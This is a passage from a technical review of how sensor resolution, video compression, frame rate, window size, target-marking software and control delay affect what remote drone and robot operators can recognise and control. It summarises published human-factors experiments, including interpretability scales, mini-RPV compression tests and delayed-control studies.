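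The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces the lists for several kinds of sensor and gives each level a rough ground resolved distance, which is the width on the ground of the narrowest cycle the image can show. Three tasks from the infrared list show how the detail needed to judge vehicles differs from the detail needed to judge people.

| Level | Ground resolved distance | Example task |
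|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20–0.40 m | Tell a sedan from a station wagon |
| 8 | 0.10–0.20 m | Identify a person's arms and legs |
| 9 | Under 0.10 m | Identify shovels, rakes or ladders in an open truck |

The example picture has a ground sample distance of 0.10 m, so its ground resolved distance is 0.20 m at best, on the border between NIIRS levels 7 and 8. An operator could probably tell a sedan from a station wagon and might make out a person's limbs, but could not expect to identify a shovel. Unlike the prediction formulas, a NIIRS level does not show how often an analyst would be wrong.

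Still-image ratings do not transfer directly to video. The usual way of building a scale relies on a close link between the sensor's properties and the quality that analysts perceive. Irvine, Fenimore and colleagues (2006) warned in *Development of a Motion Imagery Quality Metric* that movement might weaken or break that link. In *Developing an Interpretability Scale for Motion Imagery*, Irvine, Aviles and colleagues (2007) revised the method after measuring the effects of target motion, camera motion and frame rate. They based it on tasks that involve movement and validated it with a further evaluation.

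The Motion Imagery Standards Board now publishes the video scale. Chen, Chen and Blasch (2021), in *On the Development of a Classification Based Automated Motion Imagery Interpretability Prediction*, explain that each criterion combines a task, an object, an activity and a setting. One level 5 task is to track a car, van or light truck that is driving independently in medium traffic. The example operator needs at least that level to follow the car, but a level 5 rating would not mean the operator could see who was standing beside it.

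The board also publishes an equation that predicts the video level from measurements. It subtracts one level each time the ground sample distance doubles, and one each time edges become half as sharp. For noise, it subtracts

exp(0.5 × (26 − PSNR))

where PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 30 dB the loss is about 0.1 of a level, at 26 dB it is one level and at 22 dB it is more than seven, so a small increase in noise can suddenly make a usable picture useless. Further terms cover camera movement, contrast, moving objects and compression damage. Delay is not an input, and a clip that arrives ten seconds late gets the same rating as a live one.

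Chen, Chen and Blasch report that such predictions are hard to reconcile with analysts' ratings. They trained a neural network on 66 aerial clips to predict the ratings directly. In its best configuration, its average error on ten other clips was 0.41 to 0.51 of a level. Analysts had rated all 76 clips at level 7 or above, so we can't tell from this result how the network would rate poor video from a weak link.

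### People, tools and weapons

*Air Observe System* gives the size of an adult seen from above as about 0.5 m by 0.5 m. In the example picture, a person that size covers 5 by 5 pixels, or 25 in total, while the car covers 810. The person is 2.5 cycles across, so under Johnson's original criteria the probability of detecting them is 0.98, of recognizing them 0.19, and of identifying them 0.06.

Even the 0.98 assumes a fairly plain background. In experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues, which Donohue summarises, viewers needed 0.5 cycles for a 50% chance of detection in scenes with little clutter and 2.5 cycles in scenes with a lot. A person among bushes, market stalls or parked motorcycles might therefore go unnoticed half the time. The software has marked the car for the operator but does not mark bystanders. Donohue also cites Herschel Self's finding that viewers can take minutes to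 notice a clearly visible object where they do not expect one.

To make the person 14.2 cycles across, like the car, the operator would need a ground sample distance of 1.8 cm. With the same number of pixels, the picture would then cover only 22 m by 13 m, so the operator would see much less of the area around the car.

A camera looking straight down does not show height, the obvious difference between an adult and a child. A child 0.35 m across the shoulders would be only 0.15 m, or 1.5 pixels, narrower than an adult, and a bag or a thick coat could hide that difference. A slanted view or a long shadow would help show height.

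A rifle and a broom can be about the same length, so to tell them apart the viewer has to see smaller features, such as a magazine or a stock. If the feature is 5 cm wide, putting two pixels across it requires a ground sample distance of 2.5 cm. At 10 cm, the feature fills half the width of a pixel and blends into its surroundings.

Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues (2010), in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, tested a similar judgment. Actors dressed as nine types of person, including soldiers, insurgents, labourers and reporters, carried objects such as rifles, shovels, brooms and cameras. Trained observers, most of them serving military personnel, had to name the type from blurred images. V50 was between 11 and 24 for ten-second videos, depending on the sensor and time of day, and between 50 and 63 for still images.

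At 2.7 TTP cycles per Johnson cycle, these results correspond to roughly 4 to 9 cm per pixel for video and 2 cm for stills. The example picture, at 10 cm per pixel, is too coarse to meet either requirement, even for 50% success on the rescaled measure. The observers also had some advantages over the example operator, because they saw the actors from the side, one at a time, and could use clothing as a clue. But mistaking one kind of insurgent for another counted as an error, although it might make no difference to a decision to fire.

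The gap between video and stills is large, but movement may not explain all of it. In the videos, each actor walked in a square and showed every side, while a still showed only one side.

### Detail lost on the screen

The operator's screen can lose detail that the sensor captured and the link delivered. If the control station shows the 1280 by 720 picture in a window of 640 by 360 pixels, each screen pixel covers 0.20 m of ground. The probability of identifying the car drops from 0.97 to 0.59, as it would with a sensor of half the resolution. Enlarging the window restores the detail without using more bandwidth.

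Viewing distance also affects how much detail an operator can see. According to the studies that Leachtenauer reviews, each line of the image must cover 1 to 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at the viewer's eye. The pixels on a 24-inch, 1920 by 1080 screen are 0.28 mm wide. They cover 1.4 arcminutes from 70 cm away but only 0.6 from 1.5 m, so an operator who leans back or looks across at a colleague's screen may miss the finest detail unless they magnify the picture.

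Glare reduces contrast because it adds the same amount of light to bright and dark areas. Suppose the car has a brightness of 60 units on the screen and the road 40. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 0.20. If a window behind the operator adds 50 units of reflected light to both, the contrast falls to 0.10. In the TTP formula, halving the contrast reduces V by at least 29%, other things being equal. A predicted success rate of 0.80 would drop to 0.65 or lower.

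Brightness and contrast settings can also hide detail. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs note that military pilots who fly at night without goggles dim their instrument displays to between 0.1 and 0.3 foot-lamberts to keep their eyes adapted to the dark. That is 1 to 3 percent of the 10 foot-lamberts at which the eye's daylight vision begins to work well, and a dim screen makes it harder to tell similar shades of grey apart. An operator who raises the contrast to see a bright car more clearly may also turn the shadows solid black and hide anyone standing in them.

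### Checking the whole chain with a test target

Testers can measure how much detail reaches the operator by laying a board with groups of three bars on the ground and filming it from the planned height and angle. For the example system, the bars in successive groups could be 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28 m wide. The video should pass through the real encoder and link to the operator's usual screen. An operator in the normal seat, under normal lighting, then reports the narrowest bars they can still see separately.

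The result can replace the pixel count in Johnson's formula. If the narrowest bars the operator can separate are 0.14 m wide, a cycle is 0.28 m and the car is 10.2 cycles across, so the probability of identification is 0.85. If they are 0.20 m wide, the probability is 0.59.

The board needs both horizontal and vertical bars, since a display can be sharper horizontally than vertically. It also needs both pale grey and black bars, because blur and noise can erase faint detail while leaving black-and-white patterns clear. Testers should film the board from several slightly different positions, because bars exactly one pixel wide may look sharp when they line up with the pixel grid but turn uniform grey when they fall halfway between pixels. The camera should keep moving during the test and, as when measuring delay, film a busy scene.

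If the operator sees less detail than the pixel size allows, testers can compare the same frame at three points: before encoding, after decoding at full size on a good screen, and in the operator's window. The encoder or the link causes any loss of detail between the first and second points, and the control station causes any loss between the second and third.

A good result on a bar-target test does not guarantee that operators will make good decisions. Snyder (1976), in *Visual Search and Image Quality*, measured image quality at the screen surface of five television systems, using three-bar targets and a light meter, and compared the measurements with how well people found targets from a simulated aircraft. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, so even the strongest accounts for only about half of the variation in performance. A bar-target test can therefore identify an inadequate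 display, but confirming that a display is good enough requires a trial with operators.

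## How compression, frame rate and screen layout affect target recognition

Around 1980, the US Army was developing a small uncrewed aircraft, the mini-RPV (remotely piloted vehicle), that had to send video to its operator despite enemy jamming. Jamming works less well against a signal that carries less data, so the Army wanted to compress the video as far as it could without making operators miss targets.

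### The mini-RPV compression experiments

In *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System*, Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius (1980) tested 12 Hughes Aircraft Company employees who knew what military targets look like on video. The picture was 256 by 262 pixels in shades of grey. Without compression, it took 6 bits per pixel, or 3.02 Mbit/s at 7.5 frames a second. Four other conditions used fewer bits per pixel, down to 0.4.

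Each participant saw 15 scenes, which combined aerial photographs with photographs of model vehicles. In each scene, the target started 3 picture lines tall and grew in steps to nearly 48. At each step, participants said whether they saw anything that looked like a target. Once they had found it, they had to identify it as a tank, personnel carrier, self-propelled gun, truck or jeep. The table shows the average height the target had to reach before they succeeded.

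| Compression | Bits per pixel | Lines for detection | Lines for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 3.75:1 | 6.0 to 1.6 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 7.5:1 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 15:1 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

As compression increased, recognition failed before detection because it needs about twice as many lines. On these averages, participants would detect and recognise a target 10 lines tall at light compression, detect but not recognise it at 7.5:1, and miss it at 15:1. This kind of compression describes each part of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and saves space mostly by cutting bits from the fine ones. A dark shape on a pale road therefore stays visible at higher compression than the gun barrel or wheels that distinguish a tank from a truck.

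*Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, an abstract describing the same experiment, reports that recognition became significantly worse at 7.5:1 and detection only at 15:1. Detection may still have worsened at 7.5:1, where the number of lines needed rose by 60% for detection and 42% for recognition. With so few participants, even a large change can fall short of statistical significance.

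The averages also combine single vehicles and groups, for which detection differed greatly. Participants detected groups of ten parked vehicles at 3.1 to 3.5 lines at every compression level, so compression impaired detection almost only for single vehicles. At 15:1, participants never found 24% of single vehicles, even at the largest size. Participants needed 9.1 lines to recognize vehicles seen from the side and 16.7 to recognize vehicles turned 45 degrees, but each scene used only one angle, so differences between scenes may explain part of this gap.

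In a second version, six people saw only an 18-metre-wide patch of ground around the target. They always detected it at the smallest size, and they recognised it with fewer lines than the people who had to search. Similarly, an operator whose software has already marked a car doesn't have to search for the car, but still has to search for bystanders.

### Why the old ratios do not apply to modern video

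A compression ratio depends on how many bits the original picture used. In 1980, a ratio of 15:1 meant going from 6 bits per pixel to 0.4. The running example compresses 24-bit colour by a factor of about 220, to 0.11 bits per pixel, which is roughly a quarter of the lowest level in the mini-RPV experiment. Modern encoders keep the example picture usable mainly by exploiting the similarity between frames, although the 1980 results suggest it would be unusable.

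The method of compression also affected performance. Hershberger and Farnochi (1981), in *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design*, compared six studies. At about 2 bits per pixel, the method chosen for the Army aircraft caused little or no loss of performance, while two other methods reduced it by 6 to 21%. They also describe an Air Force simulation in which a system that compressed the data by 24:1 was far better than one that compressed it by 12:1. The 24:1 system sent fewer pixels but used twice as many bits for each.

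Codecs have since improved a great deal. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) reports that H.264 needs up to 50% less data than its predecessor, MPEG-2, for comparable quality, and that its successor, H.265, needs up to 50% less than H.264. These are best-case savings. The same study used a very fast encoder setting, which compresses less efficiently, and a military link that has to keep delay low may need a similar setting.

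The mini-RPV participants also looked at still photographs, without a strict time limit, whereas H.264 and H.265 rely on prediction between video frames, so the damage depends partly on what moves. These codecs also smooth the edges of blocks, which can make a picture look clean even after it has lost fine detail. Learned codecs, which use neural networks to rebuild the picture, can add sharp-looking texture that the camera never recorded. Operators can see that a blocky picture is poor, but they may not suspect that a smooth or sharp-looking one has missing or invented detail.

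Several recent compression tests measured how well software, rather than people, recognises targets. In *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026), a program sorted radar images of armoured vehicles into three types. It was right 89.3% of the time without compression and 48.0% after heavy H.265 compression. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. With JPEG 2000, an older standard, the program was right 57.7% of the time even though the compressed data used fewer bits, so H.265's advantage on ordinary video did not carry over to this task. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) found little or no correlation between popular picture-quality scores and how well software detected and recognised objects. A supplier's quality score is therefore poor evidence that target-finding software will work on compressed video.

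In a thesis on police CCTV, Tsifouti judges compressed video by whether it keeps the information the task requires, which is a more relevant standard than visual quality. Tsifouti applies this standard to people recognising faces in H.264 video and, separately, to automated systems. A buyer of a military display needs the same kind of test with the actual codec, bit rate and targets.

That test should cover several bit rates. In the mini-RPV experiment, performance stayed level down to 1.6 bits per pixel and fell steeply below that, so a system that passes at its normal bit rate may be close to the rate below which recognition collapses. Some compression methods have no such plateau. In one Army study that Hershberger and Farnochi review, the distance at which people detected vehicles rose almost linearly from 0.5 to 8 bits per pixel.

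### Frame rate

Early tests suggested that operators could detect and recognise targets at very low frame rates. Hershberger and Farnochi found no reliable difference in target recognition between 1 and 23 frames a second in one study, and no appreciable difference in detection between 1 and 30 in another. In a third, people recognised targets later at 0.23 frames a second (one frame every 4.3 s), but the difference disappeared once the researchers subtracted the wait for the first picture. That wait would still matter in use, since the simulated aircraft flew 1.5 km before the picture appeared.

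Chen and Thropp (2007) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second for many tasks, both perceptual and control tasks. About 10 frames a second gave acceptable results for many tasks. Viewers would tolerate 5, though they generally preferred 15 or more.

Studies reach different results largely because they test different tasks. One sharp frame can be enough to recognise a bridge or a parked truck, and further frames add little. Frame rate matters more when the target moves. In *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate*, Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues (2006) asked nine viewers to find and identify a faint, computer-drawn "bug" moving through 288 ten-second clips. Both tasks became significantly harder below 10 frames a second. Faster movement made the bug harder to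 detect at 1 frame a second but easier at 30, presumably because smooth motion draws the eye and large jumps do not. The figure of 10 is a rough guide because the study used so few viewers and an artificial target.

A low frame rate can also cause an operator to follow the wrong vehicle. Suppose a similar car drives 30 m behind the example car. At one frame every two seconds, each car moves 30 m between frames, so the second car appears exactly where the first one was, and the operator could easily switch to it without noticing. At 30 frames a second, each car moves only half a metre between frames, and confusion is much less likely. Robinson, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Airborne tracking resolution requirements for urban vehicles*, varied frame rate and resolution and checked whether observers knew where a vehicle had ended up. *Low- to mid-altitude temporal/spatial tracking requirements*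 (2007), by some of the same researchers, describes the equivalent experiment for people on foot. For a supervisor, knowing the target's final location is a better measure than a rating of smoothness, because it shows whether the operator is still watching the right target.

Kim and Kirollos (2026), in *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft*, stress that the effect of frame rate depends heavily on the task. They note that performance in Chen and Thropp's studies usually stopped improving below 35 frames a second, and in some cases at 5. They found no studies of frame rate in flight simulation and warn against applying results from simple visual tasks or games to flying. They could have missed relevant work, because they began their search with only the first two or three accessible papers for each set of keywords.

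In *Effects of Frame Rates up to 500 Hz*, 44 people played a shooting game, and their scores levelled off only at about 90 frames a second, far above the 15-frame threshold. Players have to aim at moving targets and react within fractions of a second. A supervisor who approves or stops an attack does not aim, so neither figure translates directly into a requirement for a supervisory display.

An operator who points the camera needs more frames than one who only watches. In a separate mini-RPV experiment, Agin and colleagues found that people searched much faster as the rate rose from 0.12 frames a second (one every eight seconds) to about 2, with little improvement after that. Centring the camera on a target with ordinary controls required 7.5 frames a second, though 3.75 may be enough. But even 0.12 was acceptable with a control system that held the picture steady on the ground and drew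 symbols showing where the camera would point next, so operators could see the effect of their commands before the next frame arrived.

Whether frame rate or resolution matters more can depend on the task and the target. In *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, Swartz, Wallace and colleagues reduced frame rate and resolution separately in video from real drone missions and measured detection, recognition and tracking. Both reductions harmed performance, but frame rate mattered more for some measures and resolution for others. In *Comparison of interpretability of 1080p30 and 720p60 motion imagery*, Fenimore, Yen and colleagues (2009) asked image analysts to compare a sharper format at 30 frames a second with a coarser one at 60. The analysts' preferences depended on the target's size and movement.

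### Several videos and smaller windows

A single operator may have to watch several aircraft at once. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2009), Carretta, Patzek and colleagues asked 24 US Air Force employees to find military targets in one-minute videos from a very small drone while also counting man-made objects. They found about 75% of the targets whether they watched one, two or four videos at a time, but false alarms rose from an average of 1.37 per person with one video to 2.16 with two and 4.83 with four.

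The number of false alarms per video hardly changed, because four videos contain four times as much footage. The total still matters to a commander, because any false alarm could lead to an attack on the wrong object. Participants' confidence fell only slightly, from 3.80 to 3.41 on a five-point scale.

In a second experiment, watching more videos did cause people to miss targets. The 18 participants watched five-minute simulated videos, each showing 250 parked vehicles. Ten were targets, identifiable by an open tailgate. Participants found 97.5% of targets with one video, 96.0% with two and 90.8% with four. Their workload ratings, on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, rose from 11 to 23 to 56. Going from one video to two roughly doubled the workload but barely changed the detection rate, so counting only hits would not have revealed this early sign of strain.

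The Air Force was considering adding replay to the screen, which would leave less room for live video, so another experiment compared two window sizes. *Multi-Aircraft Video* (Plantz, Warfield and colleagues, 2008) describes how 16 employees looked for vans, trucks, SUVs and shelters in windows of either 640 by 480 or 320 by 240 pixels. Carretta and colleagues give the results.

| Measure | One small window | One large window | Four small windows | Four large windows |
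|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified | 78.1% | 77.8% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| False alarms per person | 1.37 | 1.43 | 3.25 | 1.87 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 45.0 | 41.7 | 55.2 | 54.4 |

With four videos, shrinking the windows raised false alarms by 74% but did not reduce the number of targets people identified. Participants were just as confident with the small windows, so they apparently did not notice the extra mistakes. The increase in false alarms was the only statistically significant difference among the eight comparisons of window size in the table, and one such result could arise by chance. The comparison between one video and four is also uncertain because the researchers used different clips for each.

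Halving the resolution had no effect on hits, although the same change lowers the predicted probability of identifying the example car from 0.97 to 0.59. This is probably because the drone flew only about 53 m above the ground. If its 30-degree field of view was measured across the picture, each pixel covered about 6 cm near the centre, or 13 cm in the small window, where a five-metre van was still about 40 pixels long. The experiment therefore shows that small windows can work for large, close targets, but it does not support shrinking a picture that has barely enough detail.

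Targets also have to stay on the screen long enough for the operator to find them. In the first of these experiments, the time a target was visible had a correlation of 0.70 with how often people found it, and adding target size raised the correlation only to 0.76. *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* describes how flying lower makes targets larger but takes them out of view sooner. If the example camera pointed straight down while the aircraft flew at 30 m/s along the short side of the picture, a parked car would be visible for about 2.4 s, and an operator looking at another window during that time would miss it even if the image had more pixels.

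### Boxes, labels and confidence scores

Target-finding software usually draws a box around each object it picks out, often with a label and a confidence score. Carretta and colleagues tested these boxes in their experiment with the 250 parked vehicles. Six participants had no boxes, six had boxes from a simulated accurate system and six had boxes from a simulated poor one. Each system drew 11 boxes per video. The accurate system marked 9 of the 10 targets and 2 other vehicles, so 82% of its boxes were correct. The poor system marked 6 targets and 5 other vehicles, so 55% were correct.

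Neither the accurate system nor the poor one helped people find targets or reduced their workload. People found 95.2% of targets without boxes, 94.4% with the accurate system and 94.6% with the poor one. With the poor system, they found most of the targets it had missed and were rarely fooled by its false boxes, because the picture was clear and uncompressed and the targets were easy to find without help. The boxes also saved no searching, since participants had to scan every window to see them. Carretta and colleagues suggest sound or vibration as an alternative. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

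Boxes can make people surer of their decisions without making them better at locating targets. Carretta and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s that found this, one with infrared images and one with radar images. This is a disadvantage for a supervisor, because someone who feels surer may approve an attack sooner and look less carefully for reasons to refuse. Both studies concluded that boxes would help most when people could not find the targets unaided.

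Those are also the conditions in which people are least able to notice a wrong box. Suppose the operator judges each marked vehicle independently and is equally accurate with targets and other vehicles. The odds that a vehicle is a target, once the operator has agreed with the box, are then

odds after agreement = odds from the box × (operator's chance of being right / chance of being wrong)

With the poor system, the odds from the box are 6 to 5. If a clear picture lets the operator judge correctly 95% of the time, the operator's agreement raises the odds to 114 to 5, a probability of 96%. If a degraded picture reduces that accuracy to 60%, agreement raises the odds only to 9 to 5, or 64%.

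| System and scene | Box alone | Box and operator with clear picture | Box and operator with degraded picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, 10 targets among 250 vehicles | 82% | 99% | 87% |
| Poor system, 10 targets among 250 vehicles | 55% | 96% | 64% |
| Accurate system, 1 target among 1,000 vehicles | 10% | 67% | 14% |

The last row uses the same software as the first, but in a place where targets are rarer. For every 1,000 vehicles, there is one target, which the system would mark 90% of the time, and it would also mark about eight other vehicles. Likewise, if developers adjusted confidence scores on test footage full of targets, a box labelled "90%" will be right much less often in a town with few of them. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes the box does not influence the operator. An operator who can't see the vehicle clearly may accept the label, and the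 approval then adds no protection.

If the software that draws boxes around objects runs in the control station, it works from the same compressed video as the operator. A weak data link can then cause both to make errors at once, so their errors are not independent. If the software runs on the aircraft, it has the full sensor data and its boxes may be more reliable, but the operator cannot check them unless the aircraft also sends a sharper image of the object inside each box.

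## How delay affects control and judgment

Delay affects steering and judgment differently. Supervisors mostly watch and judge, but they also steer whenever they point a camera or take manual control.

### Correcting an error that has already changed

Suppose the example operator wants to centre the camera on a parked car 10 m to the left of the middle of the picture. Pushing the joystick moves the view across the ground at 10 m/s, so without delay the operator would let go after 1 s. With a command delay of 0.5 s and a picture delay of 1.0 s, the picture starts to move only 1.5 s after the push, and the car reaches the middle of the screen after 2.5 s. The operator then lets go, but the camera keeps moving for another 0.5 s and travels 25 m in total, which is 15 m too far. The overshoot equals the camera's speed across the ground multiplied by the round-trip delay, so a second correction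 at the same speed would miss by 15 m in the other direction.

Continuous steering can be worse, because the operator keeps adding corrections before seeing what the earlier ones did. In a simple model, the operator corrects in proportion to the error on the screen:

rate of change of error at time t = −k × (error at time t − T)

Delay limits how strongly an operator can correct an error without overshooting. In control theory, this limit depends on kT, where T is the round-trip delay plus the operator's reaction time, and k is the rate of correction divided by the size of the error. The error fades without overshoot if kT is at most 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings from side to side but shrinks, and above 1.57 the swings grow. If T is 1.5 s, the operator can remove the error at a rate of only about a quarter of its size per second without overshooting. If T is 0.2 s, the operator can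 correct 7.5 times as strongly.

Operators can therefore cope by making gentler corrections. They can also make one short movement, stop, and wait to see the result. Researchers described this "move-and-wait" strategy in the 1960s, when they were preparing to control machines in space. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, tested people's ability to track a moving target with a lag in the controls. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, showed that the time a simple task took with delay could sometimes be predicted from performance without it. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), most operators adopted move-and-wait without being told to. A rough formula for the time they need is

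time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × delay

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, confirmed that completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits. Three people used a robot arm to stack blocks, move pegs and place a plate over a peg. Black delayed their picture by 3.5 s by running one videotape through two recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. The delay increased the share of time they spent on final positioning, which needed the most precision.

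Operators can cope with delay by moving and then waiting for the picture to update, but only if the task allows it. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) asked people to follow a path with delays of up to 2.5 s. Early participants began to move and pause, so the researchers imposed a pace and a time limit. Errors then kept growing as the delay rose beyond 1.5 s, and some people could not finish within 90 s. An operator can move and wait while centring the camera on a parked car, but a moving car may leave the picture during the wait.

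*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* shows the same mechanism in a lane-keeping experiment where a computer drove the simulated car, so human adaptation played no part. The target speed was 30 km/h, and each condition had 30 attempted runs.

| Delay added to video | Delay added to commands | Measured round-trip delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
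| None | None | About 70 ms | 30 of 30 |
| 75 ms | None | About 145 ms | 28 of 30 |
| 150 ms | None | About 220 ms | 15 of 30 |
| 225 ms | None | About 295 ms | 11 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | About 295 ms | 9 of 30 |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | About 395 ms | 3 of 30 |

The paper places the collapse between 150 and 225 ms of video delay, but the largest drop was between 75 and 150 ms. The two conditions with a round-trip delay of about 295 ms gave similar results, although they split the delay differently between video and commands. This fits the model above, in which only the total delay affects steering.

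### Fighter pilots with delayed controls

Thirtyacre tested how much delay skilled pilots could tolerate in a dogfight. Each of 29 fighter pilots flew 12 engagements in a virtual-reality simulator against a computer-controlled opponent, 348 in all. The simulator added one of six delays to each engagement, from 0 to 1.25 s in steps of 0.25 s, and the pilots were not told which. Each pilot flew every delay from two starting positions. In the high-speed start, the aircraft flew towards each other at 450 knots from 3.5 nautical miles apart. In the low-speed start, they flew side by side at 250 knots, 2,000 feet apart.

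The score depended on the angles between the two aircraft near the end of the fight. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it scored 1, and a pilot directly in front of it scored −1.

| Delay | Fall in score, high-speed start | Fall in score, low-speed start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.197 | 0.351 |
| 1.25 s | 0.406 | 0.470 |

A delay of 0.25 s made no significant difference, and pilots often failed to notice it. After the low-speed start, scores fell steadily as delay increased. After the high-speed start, they levelled off, with no significant difference between 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 s, but more than half of the total fall came between 1.0 and 1.25 s. A test that compared only 0.5 s with 1.0 s would not have shown this drop.

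Thirtyacre suggests that the plateau occurred because pilots in the high-speed fight could hold a long, steady turn, and delay is noticeable only when the pilot changes what the aircraft is doing. In the low-speed fight, pilots had to keep changing direction. At short delays, their main difficulty was rolling too far or not far enough. At delays of 0.75 s or more, they also struggled to control their speed because the throttle and speed brakes responded late. In preliminary tests at 1.5 s and above, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

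The pilots could often keep an advantage even at 1.25 s, partly because their simulated aircraft was better than the opponent's, reaching 11 g in turns against 7.3 g. Thirtyacre therefore treats the fall in score as the main result. Between evenly matched aircraft, a fall of 0.406 would put the delayed pilot in a highly defensive position, and that pilot would probably lose the fight.

The delay affected only the controls, so pilots always saw the opponent's current position. This makes little difference to steering if only the round-trip delay matters, but the results cannot show how well people judge a scene from delayed images.

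### Shorter delays in robots and small drones

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* tested delays of 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms, on ten people steering a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. As delay increased, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. The increase from 200 to 300 ms was the first step that significantly reduced both speed and accuracy.

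This does not show that 200 ms is harmless, since a gradual decline at shorter delays would be hard to detect with ten people. They had practised only without delay, and the paper does not report the order in which they completed the six conditions. If everyone started at 0 ms and worked upwards, practice and tiredness could have affected the results. The paper suggests 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, partly because speed did not differ significantly between 400 and 500 ms. But speed and accuracy had already worsened at 300 ms, so a buyer should not treat 400 ms as safe.

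In *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, Singh (2025) tested delays of 10, 50 and 100 ms. Nine people with different levels of experience flew a simulated racing drone while a headset recorded their brain activity. Singh used the recordings to estimate attention, stress and other mental states. At 100 ms and medium joystick sensitivity, estimated stress was 13% above the baseline for novices, 8% for intermediate pilots and 6% for advanced pilots.

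These differences suggest that experience helps, but the evidence is weak. Singh reports no significance tests or measurements of how well people flew, and some figures conflict. The text gives a 20 to 25% rise in novices' stress at 100 ms, but the highest value in the table is 18%. The study therefore does not justify a 100 ms limit on delay in a supervisor's display.

### Picture quality, delay and confidence in remote surgery

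Delay rarely occurs alone on a poor link. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (November 2026), Chen, Fischer and colleagues varied delay, jitter, packet loss and bandwidth. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students used a robot to guide a wire through a transparent model of blood vessels while watching on video. They made 480 attempts under 15 network conditions, and after each condition they rated the picture, the delay and their confidence.

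The table compares the longest delay with the heaviest packet loss.

| Measure | 300 ms delay each way, 0.01% loss | 15 ms delay each way, 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 30 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Average errors per attempt | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Median picture rating (1 to 5) | About 4 | 1 |
| Median confidence (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |

Success rates were similar, but confidence was much lower with the damaged picture. All eight clinicians called 5% loss unacceptable for the task, even though 28 of 32 attempts succeeded.

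Across all conditions, confidence correlated more strongly with perceived picture quality than with perceived delay. Among clinicians, the average correlation was 0.72 for picture quality and 0.52 for how short the delay seemed, compared with 0.74 and 0.42 among students. People also judged the delay poorly. Their median rating of it peaked at 200 ms each way and fell at 300 ms.

An operator may feel confident with a clean picture that is dangerously old. Buyers should therefore measure delay with instruments and not rely on operators' satisfaction to show that it is short enough. Operators' ratings are still useful because they can reveal strain that a success rate hides. At 5% loss, most attempts succeeded, but people made about twice as many errors per attempt as in the best network condition.

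The comparison is limited because picture quality ranged from good to very poor, while the configured delay never exceeded 300 ms each way. A delay of a second or more might have affected confidence more strongly.

Separate limits for each network fault can also fail to account for their combined effect. In the condition modelled on a poor satellite link, Chen and colleagues set a delay of 250 ms each way and a packet loss of 1%. Limited bandwidth and jitter raised the delay to 332 ms for video and 277 ms for commands, and raised video packet loss to 5.4%. Only 25 of 32 attempts succeeded, the lowest rate in the study, although other conditions had higher settings for delay or loss.

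### Why the thresholds differ

The table compares the round-trip delays at which performance first clearly worsened. The dogfight and robot figures include only the delay the researchers added.

| Task | Range tested | First clear loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dogfight, low-speed start (Thirtyacre) | 0–1.25 s | Above 0.25 s |
| Dogfight, high-speed start (Thirtyacre) | 0–1.25 s | Above 0.5 s |
| Steering a simulated robot (*The Effects of Communication Delay*) | 0–0.5 s | 0.2–0.3 s |
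| Computer keeping a car in its lane (*Nonlinear Performance Degradation*) | 0.07–0.4 s | 0.15–0.22 s |
| Guiding a wire, delay varied alone (Chen and colleagues) | 0.03–0.6 s | None found |

Speed is one reason for the differences. In 0.25 s, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 25 cm, while the example car travels 3.75 m. But delay hurt the pilots' performance less after the high-speed start, so speed alone does not determine the threshold. It also depends on how often the operator has to change the command.

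Tasks also differ in what happens while the operator waits. An aircraft keeps flying, whereas a surgical guidewire largely stays where it is when the operator stops pushing. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, adding up to 1 s of delay did not significantly change the time operators took to guide a wire through coronary arteries, although they noticed delays of 400 ms or more.

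Practice can raise the threshold, since people learn how far ahead to act. In a study by Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, people controlled a robot arm by moving their own arms. The effect of delay depended on whether the robot started late or moved slowly, and people quickly developed strategies for coping. Individual skill also matters. One of Thirtyacre's pilots still averaged a score of 0.668 with a delay of 1.25 s.

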